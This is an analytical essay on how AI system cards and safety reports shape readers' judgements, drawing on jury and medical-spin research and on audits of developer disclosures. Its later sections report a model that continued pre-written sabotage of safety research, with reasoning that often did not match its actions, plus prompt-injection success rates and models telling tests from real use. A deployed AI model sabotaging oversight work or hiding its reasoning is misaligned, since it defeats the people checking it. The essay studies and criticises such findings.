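Experiments on whether it helps to present evidence first or last have given conflicting results. *Witnesses and Their Testimony* (1982), by D. C. Pennington (not Nancy Pennington, who wrote up the story experiment), found the most guilty verdicts when the strongest prosecution witnesses came first. Most later studies have found a recency effect, in which the last evidence counts for more. *Defendant Should Have the Last Word*, by Engel, Glöckner and Timme, tested the two possibilities against each other on 221 people and then on 332, and found a recency effect. Stetson University's *Order as a Form of Persuasion* (2022), a commentary for trial lawyers, called the conclusions "surprising". Lawyers who teach advocacy often assume that the side that tells its story first has the advantage, because jurors then see later facts that fit the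 story as confirming it and explain away those that don't.

Some of the conflict may come from when people have to give their judgement. Qiao and Lagnado, in *Speak Last and Step-by-Step*, gave 159 people a case loosely based on that of Sally Clark, a British mother tried over the deaths of her two sons. Some participants rated the probability of guilt after each of eight pieces of evidence. Their final ratings averaged 67% when the prosecution evidence came last and 48% when the defence evidence did. Others rated it only after each side's full set of evidence, and for them the order made no detectable difference. In a second study, 93 people judged the first set piece by piece and the second set as a whole, and order again had no detectable effect.

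Qiao and Lagnado also asked participants how likely each piece of evidence would be if the defendant were guilty, and how likely if she were innocent. The ratio of these two estimates is a likelihood ratio, which the researchers could use to calculate what each person should believe given their own estimates. People who judged the evidence piece by piece came fairly close to the calculated answer, but they were also the group whose conclusions depended on the order of the evidence. The order had presumably affected their estimates. Attaching probabilities to safety arguments may therefore not fix them, because someone can do the arithmetic correctly on estimates that the presentation has already biased.

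None of this supports a simple rule that the executive summary influences readers most because it comes first. Any readers who reach a qualification on page 181 may well give it full weight, or more.

### Knowing that an argument is one-sided

Readers know that developers write their own system cards, so they might be expected to allow for this. Brenner, Koehler and Tversky (1996), in *On the Evaluation of One-sided Evidence*, tested whether people make such allowances when doing so should be easy. About 140 students read short accounts of six legal disputes. Some saw both sides' arguments, and others saw one side's arguments or only the background. Each student guessed how many of 20 jurors, who had all read both sides, had voted for the plaintiff.

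The experimenters repeatedly told students who had read only one side's arguments that the jurors had seen more. The missing arguments were easy to predict and contained no facts beyond those in the background. Even so, students who had read only the plaintiff's arguments guessed 12.3 votes on average, those who had read only the defendant's guessed 9.5, and those who had read both sides guessed 11.3.

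The one-sided readers were also slightly more confident. Each student gave a range meant to have a 90% chance of containing the true number of votes. The ranges averaged 10.4 votes wide for one-sided readers and 11.1 for those who had seen everything, although people who know less should give wider ranges. Students who saw only the plaintiff's side were less accurate than fully informed readers, and those who saw only the defendant's side were about equally accurate.

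When 203 other students watched actors argue two of the cases on video, the gap between those who heard only one side and those who heard only the other grew to nearly five votes. The ranges differed by about as much as before.

In the first experiment, the bias was largest when both sides had strong arguments. This pattern is uncertain because there were only six cases, but it is plausible, because people who hear only one side will usually still reach the right answer when the evidence is overwhelming. A one-sided account could mislead readers more when the developer itself finds the decision close, as Anthropic did when it judged that Mythos 5 fell short of its higher biological threshold.

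Brenner and colleagues also found a simple remedy. In their last experiment, 149 students saw one side of each of two disputes. Half of them first marked on a five-point scale whether they expected the other side's arguments to be weaker or stronger. This cut the gap between the two kinds of reader from 7.1 votes to 2.7. The students rated the missing arguments as only slightly weaker on average, so before being asked they had mostly overlooked the other side rather than dismissed it.

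The experiment suggests that even a reviewer with only five minutes might benefit from asking how strong a counter-case would be. Safety engineers who write a counter-case do this more thoroughly.

These students differ from the readers of a system card in two important ways. The students had no reason to trust one side less than the other, while a sceptical reader may discount everything a company writes about its own product, which would make the bias smaller. But the students had all the facts and lacked only the other side's arguments. A developer also chooses which facts to publish, and a reader can't correct for an unpublished failed test by imagining what the other side might say.

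### When more detail convinces people, and when it doesn't

A story also adds detail, which can change how likely something seems. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky, in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, summarise research showing that listing the components of a possibility generally raises the probability people assign to it, while listing the components of the alternative lowers it.

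For example, "the model will help someone cause a disaster" is at least as likely as "the model will help someone cause a disaster with a cyberattack, a pathogen or sabotaged research", because it covers every case the second does. Most people will probably still find the second more likely. A developer that lists every route to harm might therefore make its model seem more dangerous than a competitor's model whose card has one vague sentence about harm.

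Detail can also mislead in the developer's favour. The clearest form of this error is the conjunction fallacy, which Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described and named in 1983. People judge that two things are more likely to be true together than one of them is on its own, which is impossible. Anthropic claims that the April jump in its capability index had a one-off cause and that progress then returned to its usual pace. This account can't be more probable than either claim alone, because it requires both to be true. But the second claim makes the first easier to believe, because together they explain the whole graph.

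Steven Sloman, Philip Fernbach and Adam Darlow found that people given weak evidence for a prediction can consider it less likely than people given no evidence, as Brown University (2011) reported. In one example, the researchers told people that wider use of hybrid and electric cars could reduce carbon emissions, and that the Senate had passed a $250 tax credit for buying one. The credit is only a weak reason to expect more of these cars, and it may distract people from better reasons they would otherwise have thought of.

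Jury research has produced a similar but less certain result. Hastie writes in the main text of his review that "a weak defense story is worse than no story at all". His footnote gives conviction rates of 48–54% with a weak defence story and 42–45% with none, but says the difference was not statistically reliable. He also cites similar results from another team, so the claim may be right. But readers who skip the footnote will think his own data establish it. The same problem occurs in system cards when a caveat is separated from the claim it qualifies.

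If weak evidence does backfire on readers of system cards, a company that honestly reports a marginal test might persuade fewer people than one that leaves it out. That would give developers an incentive to omit such tests.

### Spin in summaries of medical trials

A system card's executive summary most closely resembles the abstract of a medical paper. Both condense many results into a page or two for readers who may not read the rest. Abstracts often contain spin, which is wording that makes results look more favourable than the data show. *Classification and prevalence of spin in abstracts of non-randomized studies evaluating an intervention* cites an earlier survey that found spin in more than half of the abstract conclusions of randomised trials with a non-significant main result.

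Boutron, Altman and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results of Randomized Controlled Trials*, tested whether spin affects expert readers. They collected published abstracts of cancer trials whose main result was not statistically significant but whose conclusion put a favourable spin on it, and rewrote each one without the spin. They randomly assigned half of 300 clinicians to assess an original abstract and the other half to assess a rewritten one. The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome* reported that the clinicians who read the spun versions rated the treatment as more beneficial.

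The researchers recruited clinicians who had written up trials, run them or reviewed grant applications. These readers should have known what a non-significant result means. The abstracts were real ones that journal editors had accepted. The experiment is therefore much closer than any of the jury studies to a specialist reading a developer's summary. But it tests only the effect of the abstract, and a clinician deciding how to treat a patient might also read the full paper.

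Patients and their caregivers react to spin too. Boutron's *Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of "spin" in health news* compared news stories about drug studies with and without spin. The table shows readers' average ratings of the treatment's benefit.

| Type of study in the news story | With spin | Without spin | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-clinical, before tests in people | 7.5 | 5.8 | 1.7 (1.0–2.3) |
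| Early trials without randomisation | 7.6 | 5.8 | 1.8 (1.0–2.5) |
| Late randomised trials | 7.2 | 4.9 | 2.3 (1.4–3.2) |

These effects are substantial, roughly 0.7 to 0.9 of a standard deviation. Drugs that work in the laboratory often fail in patients, so readers should be much more cautious about pre-clinical studies than about late trials. But they gave both about the same scores when there was spin, and gave pre-clinical studies slightly higher scores when there wasn't. The stories were about different treatments, so the comparison isn't a fair one. Still, it suggests that removing spin may not be enough if readers don't know how well a type of test predicts real-world results. Readers of a system card have the same difficulty when a hacking puzzle stands in for an attack on a power grid.

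### Why leaving out the story wouldn't solve the problem

Readers will probably make up their own story if a cautious developer publishes only tables and lets them decide. In *The O.J. Simpson Stories*, Hastie and Pennington (1996) explain why jurors need a story. Evidence reaches them out of order and with gaps, and they often can't tell what one statement means until they have heard several others. Readers of a system card have a similar problem, since a score and the account of how hard the testers tried may be in different chapters.

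According to Hastie and Pennington, people accept a story if it accounts for most of the evidence (coverage) and is coherent. A coherent story contains no contradictions, matches what the person knows about the world, and has no missing parts. People are more confident in a story if no other story meets these criteria equally well (uniqueness).

Some of these are good standards for judging a safety argument. A story with high coverage has to explain the inconvenient results as well as the convenient ones. Uniqueness is close to what a likelihood ratio measures, which is how much better one explanation predicts the evidence than another. How complete a story feels is a less reliable standard, because people often fill gaps by inferring causes and motives that nobody has established.

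A definite story is also easier to criticise. In the Simpson trial, the prosecution committed itself early to a detailed account of the police investigation, and the defence found many small inconsistencies in it. That hurt the prosecution, but outside reviewers of an AI model need an account they can criticise in this way. Readers can challenge Anthropic's explanation of its shifted trendline because the company wrote it out. If it had published only a table of index scores, each reader would have supplied a private explanation that nobody else could check.

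The jury experiment suggests that telling the opposing story equally well is a better remedy than removing the story. When both sides' evidence was in story order, the conviction rate was close to the rate when both were in witness order. A developer could similarly present the most plausible account in which its model is dangerous alongside the account in which it is safe. The students' increased confidence is a reason for caution, but neither side would gain an advantage from its presentation alone.

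### Whether regulators and specialist reviewers would react in the same way

Most of this evidence comes from students who had no stake in the outcome and spent little time on the task. Regulators and specialist reviewers know more, can spend weeks on a decision and may have to defend it in public. They can also ask the developer questions, which no juror or news reader in these experiments could do.

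Expertise doesn't seem to protect people much against order effects. Wojciechowski, White and colleagues (2025), in *Order Effects and the Evaluation Bias in Legal Decision Making*, gave summaries of real Polish criminal cases to 40 judges, 18 prosecutors, 22 attorneys and 40 people without legal training. Participants rated how likely the suspects were to be guilty, sometimes halfway through as well as at the end. The evidence presented last influenced the final rating more. Giving a rating halfway through also made the final one more extreme in the direction of the later evidence. The researchers found no sign that the legal professionals were less susceptible to either bias than the other participants.

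This result doesn't prove that lawyers and lay people are equally biased. The groups were small, and the difference between their order effects was fairly close to statistical significance (p = 0.073). The researchers did not preregister the study. Participants also read the booklets at home, where nobody could check that they followed the intended order, though a later laboratory study found both effects again. The experiment varied the order of the evidence, not how well it held together as a story, so it doesn't directly test whether judges would respond to story order as the students did.

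The results from medicine are mixed. Wojciechowski and colleagues describe an experiment in which family doctors gave too much weight to the latest information when diagnosing. Another team later re-examined the task, presented the information in different formats, and found no order effect. Format may therefore matter as much as readers' expertise, and developers can change a format more easily than they can train their readers.

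Experts' own experience also affects which explanations they find plausible. Hastie and Pennington argue that black and white Americans reacted differently to the Simpson verdict partly because black Americans knew of many more cases of police misconduct, which made it easier to believe that a detective had planted evidence. By the same logic, a reviewer who has seen models hide their abilities will find that explanation for a low score more plausible than will a reviewer who has only read about it. This could make experts less likely to be misled by a reassuring summary, or make them see deception where there isn't any. Two experts could also disagree about the same card for reasons that have little to do with its contents.

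The experiments described here are good evidence that presentation can change people's conclusions, including those of some experts. But none of them used a system card or a safety case, or asked anyone to judge whether an AI model was safe, so they can't show how much a particular card misleads its readers. The findings seem to apply most to people who read only the executive summary, because they are in nearly the same position as the clinicians who read abstracts, and least to a team that spends weeks with the full document and can request more data.

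A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could take a real executive summary and write a second version that reports the same results but puts each qualification next to the claim it limits. For example, "on the expected trendline" in the June card would become "on a trendline that already includes April's jump". A third version could present the argument as a safety case diagram. Each specialist or lay reader would get one version at random, estimate the chance that the model had crossed a threshold, and say whether they would approve its release. If the specialists gave much the same answers whichever version they read, developers could reasonably argue that the wording of a summary matters less than critics think.

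## Audits of what published documents say and leave out

To audit a system card, an auditor lists the information someone would need to check a claim, then checks how much of it the document contains. If something essential is missing, the document doesn't support the conclusion. The conclusion may still be true, because the developer may have good evidence that it chose not to publish. A gap also doesn't prove that anyone was misled, since the audit doesn't test what readers took from the document.

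### STREAM, a checklist for chemical and biological tests

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) published a checklist of this kind in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. STREAM stands for "A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports". Medicine has had similar guidelines for years, called CONSORT, for reporting clinical trials.

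The checklist has six groups of questions. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological ability, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks that produce a score. It doesn't cover red-teaming or studies of uplift, meaning how much better people do with a model's help than without it.

| Group | What a report should contain |
|---|---|
| Threat relevance | The danger the test relates to, the results that would rule it in or out, an example question |
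| Construction and grading | The number of questions, the answer format, how the graders worked and whether they agreed |
| Elicitation | The exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, the prompting and tools |
| Performance | Average or best scores, uncertainty, the number of runs, results under other conditions |
| Baseline | How well humans did and who they were, or another comparison with reasons for using it |
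| Interpretation | The conclusion and its link to the evidence, what would falsify it, how long staff had to interpret the results, any disagreements |

There are 28 questions, but some are alternatives, such as one set for human graders and another for automated ones, so at most 23 apply to any one test. Each has a minimum standard for partial credit and a higher one for full credit. A company can withhold dangerous details and still get credit if an independent body that has seen them vouches for them in the report.

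McCaslin and colleagues say that STREAM measures the quality of the reporting, not of the tests or the conclusions drawn from them. A developer could therefore get full marks for describing a useless test perfectly. They justify the standard partly by pointing to Volkswagen, which manipulated emissions tests on its diesel cars, and Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx. These are odd examples, because a company willing to do that could also fill in the checklist dishonestly. The checklist is more useful for preventing omissions by company staff, who write these reports under intense time pressure and forget, or don't bother, to include things that an outsider needs.

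### How three reports from 2025 scored

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who had helped write STREAM, applied it to OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). The companies released these reports between April and June 2025, before STREAM existed, so none of them could have been aiming for a good score.

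For most tests, two of the three researchers independently rated every criterion and wrote down their reasons. All three then met to settle disagreements, by consensus if they could and occasionally by majority vote. Before finalising the ratings, they sent them to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections. The procedure is careful, but the researchers acknowledge that the ratings still involve subjective judgement.

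Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria and fully met eight. These totals count a criterion as met if any company met it for any test, so they overstate how well any one report did. OpenAI at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to a test of laboratory protocols, but only 8 of 22 for its long-form questions on biological risk. Anthropic's highest total on any test was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19.

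Some of the gaps would be easy to fill. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used a version of the same virology test, made by the non-profit SecureBio. Google gave confidence intervals for its result but no human baseline, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave the baseline but no confidence intervals. Publishing either would not reveal a secret or help anyone build a weapon, so each company could have reported both.

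No report even partly met the other seven criteria, which is more of a concern. Partial credit requires every element of the minimum standard, so a company could have disclosed something relevant and still received no credit. Three of the seven matter most for judging a safety conclusion.

One omission is an example question. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 on 33 private questions about biological weapons, which it described as covering "specific steps of the weaponization pathway". A reader can't tell from this whether the model had to recall facts or plan an experiment, which would imply very different levels of danger. Reed and colleagues think one example, redacted if necessary, would mostly clear this up without compromising the test.

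Another is a full account of elicitation, which can matter a lot, as the invented figures for weak and strong elicitation illustrated. Companies can publish this information when they want to. In its June 2026 card, Anthropic reported a hacking benchmark built on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. It gave the number of attempts per flaw (five for Mythos 5) and the limit of 300 turns, and it noted that all safeguards were off. It also repeated the test with a prompt telling the model to keep going whenever it gave up early. This raised the average from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16 steps, so giving up early apparently wasn't lowering the score much.

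The third is a statement of what results would falsify the conclusion. Without one, a developer can decide that the model is safe enough whatever it scores. Mowshowitz made the same complaint about a document written more than a year later, when he asked what higher number would have triggered Anthropic's CB-2 threshold.

These three reports were among the most detailed of their time. Reed and colleagues chose companies that had promised to test for these risks and had published enough to compare. They note that some other companies had released no report for their leading models. The industry average in 2025 must therefore have been lower.

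### Counting 412 claims

Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance*, which appeared at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, provides a much broader count. It rated the verifiability of 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale based on OECD policy guidance. The middle row of the table is the remainder.

| Rating | All claims | Safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Well supported | 38.1% | 26.3% |
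| In between | 41.8% | 45.6% |
| Unsubstantiated | 20.1% | 28.1% |

The sample doesn't support the conclusion that only a quarter of AI companies' safety claims are well supported. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face, where anyone can share a model, and from 24 reports by HELM, a Stanford project that runs many models through the same benchmarks. The HELM reports aren't developers' accounts of their own models, and the model cards range from careful documents by large companies to a few paragraphs by a hobbyist. Few of these documents resemble a 319-page system card for a frontier model.

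The figures could be too high or too low for frontier cards. Large developers report far more tests, which should leave fewer claims unsupported, but they also rely more on private tests and internal data that outsiders can't check.

Mahule's interval of 33.5% to 42.8% for the share of well-supported claims should also be wider. It is almost exactly what 412 independent claims would give, but these claims came from only 92 documents, about four or five per document. A careless author probably leaves several claims unsupported at once, so the claims aren't independent. The estimate for safety claims is probably even less precise. Its two percentages would fit as few as 57 claims (15 well supported and 16 unsubstantiated). If there were only 57, chance alone could move the well-supported share of 26.3% by about 11 points either way.

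That leaves the modest finding that many documents about AI models make claims their readers can't check, and that safety claims seem harder to check than the rest. The finding about safety claims is the more interesting one for system cards, and it would be easy to test by applying the same scale to a sample of frontier cards.

### Adding human scores to Google's chart

Counting omissions gives each one equal weight, although some change what a result means. For example, Google's chart of chemical and biological tests for Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six tests with those of earlier Gemini models. Readers could learn only that the new model was somewhat better than the old ones, as they would expect.

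Reed and colleagues redrew the chart with human experts' scores from published research. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored above the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three. Google's scores were the same in both charts, but without the expert comparison they had looked like routine progress.

The new chart also has a flaw. On the virology test, the experts had to pick out every correct answer, while Gemini had to choose only one. The second format is much easier, and the same model can score noticeably differently on the two, so the comparison makes Gemini look stronger against the experts than it was. Reed and colleagues disclose the mismatch in the caption, but not in the sentence of the main text that counts the model's wins.

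Reed and colleagues describe a score below the experts' level as a natural threshold for ruling out a risk. Google couldn't have used that argument for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored like an expert in the redrawn chart. The chart doesn't prove that the model was dangerous, since someone can do well on multiple-choice questions about virology and still be very bad at laboratory work. But Google needed to explain why a model with that score would still be of little help to an attacker.

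### Why did strong scores count as safe?

Zach Stein-Perlman runs AI Lab Watch, a website that tracks what AI companies do about safety. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), he complains less about missing details than about missing reasoning. In his view, the companies published results that often looked alarming and announced that the models were safe enough, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion.

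OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. It published o3's results on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did so well on the first that OpenAI described the test as close to saturation, the point where scores are too high to tell models apart. On the other three, it matched or clearly beat the experts. Stein-Perlman thinks these results suggest that o3 had already crossed the threshold. The phrase "on the cusp" implies that OpenAI had some idea of where the threshold was, but it didn't publish that.

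Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet "consistently or completely" help people through the key bottlenecks in making a weapon. That could explain why expert-level scores were tolerable. But the published evidence was the six multiple-choice tests, which don't measure whether the model helps people through those bottlenecks. Google mentioned open-ended red-teaming, which might have measured this, but didn't give the results. Stein-Perlman couldn't tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or thought it would be safe even if it were stronger.

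His most striking example comes from comparing two Anthropic system cards. According to Stein-Perlman, the card for Claude Sonnet 3.7 described a set of biology tests called LAB-Bench as saturated, and Anthropic wrote that it would "no longer consider it a valid rule-out evaluation". In the next card, for Claude 4, Anthropic used LAB-Bench again and reported that its models were below the threshold, but didn't mention its earlier warning.

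Anthropic might have changed the threshold or decided that its earlier judgement was too harsh, and Stein-Perlman accepts that some changes like this could be justified. But readers of the second card could not have known that anything needed explaining. The score was presumably accurate, but the card omitted information about what the score could prove, so checking the numbers would not have revealed the problem. Anthropic handled a similar case better in its June 2026 card. It left out the hacking benchmark Cybench, as it had for Opus 4.8, and explained that the benchmark was largely saturated.

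The reports on hacking had the same problem in a milder form. Anthropic wrote that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Sonnet 3.7 on three simulated networks, but didn't give the result. Sonnet 3.7 had already beaten two of the three, so Opus 4 had little room to improve on it. Stein-Perlman concedes that Google's hacking scores were low enough to suggest safety, although Google hadn't stated its thresholds there either.

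One reader who commented on the essay defended the companies' high thresholds. He argued that tests don't require long memory or learning on the job, so a model can beat experts on a test and still be much less useful than an expert in practice. This is a sensible reason to discount a high score, but it would apply about equally to all the models, and the same reader couldn't see why Anthropic then thought that Opus 4 might be dangerous and Sonnet 4 wasn't. Another reader asked who gets to decide what a good test is. Stein-Perlman doesn't need to answer that, because he mostly wants companies to explain how they interpret their results and what would change their minds, which they can do even if they completely disagree with him about where the threshold should be.

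The essay is one critic's selection of examples, and he describes his cases of poor elicitation as cherry-picked. It covers the same companies as the STREAM comparison and mostly the same models, so the two audits examine largely the same small group of documents. Although one used a scoring rubric and the other a close reading, both found that the companies hadn't stated what result would have changed their conclusion.

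Stein-Perlman thinks Meta was wrong to rule out dangerous hacking ability based on its tests, because the elicitation was so poor. He also thinks the model didn't have the ability, so in his view Meta's conclusion was true but its evidence didn't support it. This is a problem because Meta would have cleared a dangerous model just as easily by the same reasoning.

The gap remains in at least one part of Anthropic's June 2026 card. Anthropic has two tiers for models that could run covert influence campaigns online, and a model reaches the higher one if it can run a deceptive campaign from start to finish with less than 10% human oversight. Anthropic tested a version of Mythos 5 with less training to refuse on a simulated social media platform and scored it against 70 criteria, such as posting at realistic times. The model met 67.1% of them in a voter suppression campaign and 46.8% in one meant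 to inflame social divisions. Anthropic judged that it would still need substantial human direction and hadn't reached the higher tier.

That is quite plausible for a model that misses a third to a half of the criteria. However, the threshold is a share of human oversight and the score is a share of criteria met, and Anthropic doesn't explain how to convert one into the other, so readers can't tell whether a score of 80% would have crossed the threshold. This made little difference to this release because the finished model refused these tasks almost immediately, but it would matter more if somebody found a way around the refusals.

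### The regressions in the June 2026 card

Another type of audit compares a document's headline with its contents. The Centre for AI Security and Safety (CAISS) at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, did this for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 system card, which it also compared with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* summarises the findings, chiefly the accusation that the card reports several declines in safety "quietly beneath a reassuring headline". The CAISS researchers consider this their strongest evidence that Anthropic's presentation flatters the model.

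The leading example is that Mythos 5 is about seven times more likely than older models to compromise safety research. The figure comes from testing by the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), whose results Anthropic prints on pages 129 to 131. The testers gave the model research tasks and checked whether it would sabotage them. It never did when it started a task from scratch. In a second test, they wrote the opening of the session themselves so that the model appeared to have already started sabotaging the work, then let it continue. A pre-release version of Mythos 5 actively continued the sabotage 14% of the time, compared with 2% for Mythos Preview and 1% for both Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

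The sevenfold rise is real, and compared with the two Opus models the rise is fourteenfold. But both figures apply only to sessions in which somebody else had already written the misbehaviour. Simula's summary omits this condition, so readers will probably conclude that the model sabotages research on its own, which the testers looked for and didn't find.

The summary also describes compromising safety research as working against attempts to test the model's own behaviour. UK AISI, describing an earlier round of these tests, gave a different kind of example, in which models work on the behaviour and autonomy of hypothetical future models. By the definition used here, Simula has overstated the scope of the result, and it accuses Anthropic of something similar.

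The complaint about placement is still fair. UK AISI called the increase "noteworthy" and gave two reasons it matters. A model might drift into misbehaviour during real use, perhaps because it misunderstood what the user wanted, and this tendency would make the model more likely to continue. One misbehaving copy might also be able to trigger misbehaviour in others.

Simula's summary omits another of the testers' findings, which is arguably more worrying. When Mythos 5 continued the sabotage from an opening that included some reasoning written for it, its own reasoning didn't match its actions 69% of the time. UK AISI treats this mismatch as covert behaviour. The figure was 68% for Mythos Preview, 15% for Opus 4.7 and zero for Opus 4.8, though the older models continued the sabotage so rarely that their percentages must be based on few cases.

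None of this is in the executive summary, where Anthropic describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8" and slightly behind Mythos Preview. Anthropic's launch announcement used similar words. Both statements average over many kinds of behaviour, and as averages they may well be accurate. Anthropic mentions the continuation result on pages 53 and 100, without figures. There it says it doesn't consider the result "actively dangerous", because the model was continuing actions it hadn't chosen, and reports having seen similar results with earlier models. That last point is hard to reconcile with the jump from 1% or 2% to 14%, unless Anthropic meant other tests or older models. UK AISI described the implications for real use as uncertain and its own tests as having "substantial limitations", partly because the models could tell the tests from real use when asked to.

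Simula also mentions prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the model reads. This is better evidence for its case than the sevenfold figure. The table shows how often such attacks succeeded with Anthropic's safeguards on and the models using extended reasoning.

| Setting | Mythos 5 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | Mentioned in the executive summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
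| Coding | 0.41% | 0.0% | 2.09% | Yes |
| Operating a computer | 0.46% | 0.32% | 5.11% | Yes |
| Browsing the web | 6.5% | 2.0% | 0.5% | No |

In the executive summary, Anthropic calls Mythos 5 "broadly comparable" to the other two models. It mentions the two settings in which Mythos 5 came between them and an outside benchmark on which the model had the best result yet. It leaves out browsing, where attacks succeeded thirteen times as often as with Opus 4.8. On page 91, Anthropic calls Fable 5 "our most robust generally-available model", but in the browsing results on page 97, Opus 4.8, which was also generally available, did far better with the same safeguards.

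The conclusion covers agents in general, but the results in one of the three settings, browsing, contradict it. Anthropic could reply that it meant the model without its safeguards, since the gap in browsing almost disappears when they are off (29.7% for Mythos 5 and 31.5% for Opus 4.8). It had also built new safeguards that stopped every attack in the browsing test, and planned to introduce them across its products. Both points are good, but neither explains why the summary includes only the favourable results.

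Simula's third example is weaker. On page 3, in the executive summary, Anthropic reports "some regressions" in how the model responds to talk of suicide and self-harm. The paragraph opens by calling the model similar to earlier ones, and adds that changes to the instructions in Anthropic's own app largely fixed the problem. Other companies that build products on the model wouldn't necessarily get those instructions. Still, anyone who reads the summary will learn about the decline, so it's difficult to call it hidden.

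Simula also criticizes a safeguard that made the model worse at some advanced tasks without telling the user. Anthropic revised the card on 11 June, two days after its release, and noted in the list of changes that it had altered how this safeguard works. In the revised version, requests related to building frontier AI models go to an older Opus model, and people using Anthropic's apps are notified of the switch. Anyone who checks Simula's criticism against the current card will therefore find a different safeguard. Audits need to state which version of a document they used, because developers can edit these documents after publication.

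Simula also found that outsiders can't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results, because they depend on internal tools, large budgets or settings that the public can't use. The card confirms this. Anthropic ran its hacking tests with all safeguards off, which ordinary customers can't do, and even UK AISI needed special access to build its more realistic tests.

CAISS credits Anthropic with giving more information than OpenAI or Google on how its models compare with competitors' and on contamination, meaning test questions that leaked into the training data. It also criticizes Anthropic for no longer disclosing some details about contamination, so the company seems to disclose less than it used to but still more than the other two. CAISS found comparable declines in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and regards the pattern as common to frontier developers.

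Close readings of published documents tend to reward developers for disclosing less. CAISS could criticise Anthropic over the sabotage result only because Anthropic had published its outside tester's findings, including the unflattering ones. A company that commissioned no such test, or withheld the result, would have given an auditor much less to criticise. Scoring documents against a fixed checklist reduces this problem, because an absent test counts against the developer.

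Developers can easily put unfavorable findings near the front of a document when they want to. Anthropic did this in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1. On page 2, it raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, calling it "low rather than very low", and gave its reason in the next sentence, so a reader in a hurry sees the change and its cause together.

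### A review by another Claude model

Every auditor so far has worked from published text, so none could compare it with what the company knew and left out. Anthropic tried an unusual way to address this for the June card. It gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment assessment and access to many of the company's internal chat channels, and asked whether the draft misrepresented anything or excluded important concerns. Anthropic printed the model's answer on pages 102 and 103.

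The review called the draft fair and accurate, and said it presented UK AISI's findings in full. It also noted that the assessment doesn't cover every problem Anthropic found and fixed during development, and that commercial sensitivity limits the detail in a few places. Most usefully, it disclosed that Anthropic's staff had expected some of the regressions as likely side effects of decisions made to improve the model in other ways. The card doesn't explain those decisions. This is a significant gap in a safety argument, because readers can't judge whether the regressions were worth accepting without knowing what Anthropic gained in return.

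The favourable verdict deserves little weight. Anthropic trained the reviewer, wrote its instructions and chose which channels it could read. The reviewer also got confused about its task, describing the assessment as being about "my alignment properties" when it was reviewing a different model. Anthropic thought the review's tone was slightly warmer than its list of possible concerns justified. Anthropic had asked the reviewer to examine only the alignment section, so its task did not cover the executive summary, which leaves out the British result.

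## Results that changed when tests were run or scored differently

A reader can notice that a system card leaves out a detail about a test, but can't tell from the card alone whether the detail mattered. One way to find out is to repeat the test under other conditions. The omission was harmless unless the score changes a lot, which would mean the published result depended on a choice that readers may never have noticed. Even then, the developer's conclusion can hold, because a model that scores three times higher than reported may still be too weak to do harm.

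### One virology test, two answer formats

For the *o3 and o4-mini system card* of April 2025, OpenAI tested its models on 350 SecureBio virology questions about laboratory experiments that had gone wrong. It used a version in which the model picks one answer to each question. OpenAI wrote that all its models, even the older GPT-4o, beat the human average of 40%. In its chart, o3 had the same score as the earlier o1, so the new model seemed no better.

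SecureBio later gave both models a harder version, in which they had to find every correct answer to a question. Reed and colleagues compared the results:

| Format | o1 | o3 | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick one correct answer | 59% | 59% | 40% |
| Find every correct answer | 35% | 44% | 22% |

(The 22% is the expert average that Anthropic printed in its June 2026 card. The experts behind the two averages may not be the same people.)

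o3 probably had improved after all. If the harder version also had about 350 questions, chance could move the 9-point gap by only about 7 points either way. Reed and colleagues suggest that the easier version may have been close to saturation for these models.

The harder format is better at detecting progress, but it can make a small gain in virology knowledge look larger. Suppose each question contained five statements, and a model's chance of getting each one right was independent of the others. A model that was right about 81% of statements would get all five right 35% of the time, and one that was right about 85% would do so 44% of the time. The whole 9-point difference in scores could therefore come from a gain of about 4 points in accuracy on individual statements.

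OpenAI has a partial defence, because it stated which format it had used and SecureBio hadn't yet published its recommended one. OpenAI also used an early set of questions that differed slightly from the final one, so the format may not explain the whole change. But Anthropic had already used the harder version for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released earlier that year, and described it as the most challenging variant. OpenAI's card also shows that it understood how much format can matter. In the same card, OpenAI turned 108 multiple-choice questions about laboratory protocols into open-ended ones, explained that this made them harder, and recruited 19 scientists with PhDs to set a new baseline.

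The new scores contradict the impression that o3 was no better than o1 at virology, but they don't overturn OpenAI's conclusion that o3 fell short of its "High" threshold for biological risk. The virology test never supported that conclusion, since o3 beat the human average in both formats. Its lead looks larger in the harder format, where it scored about twice as high as the experts instead of one and a half times as high.

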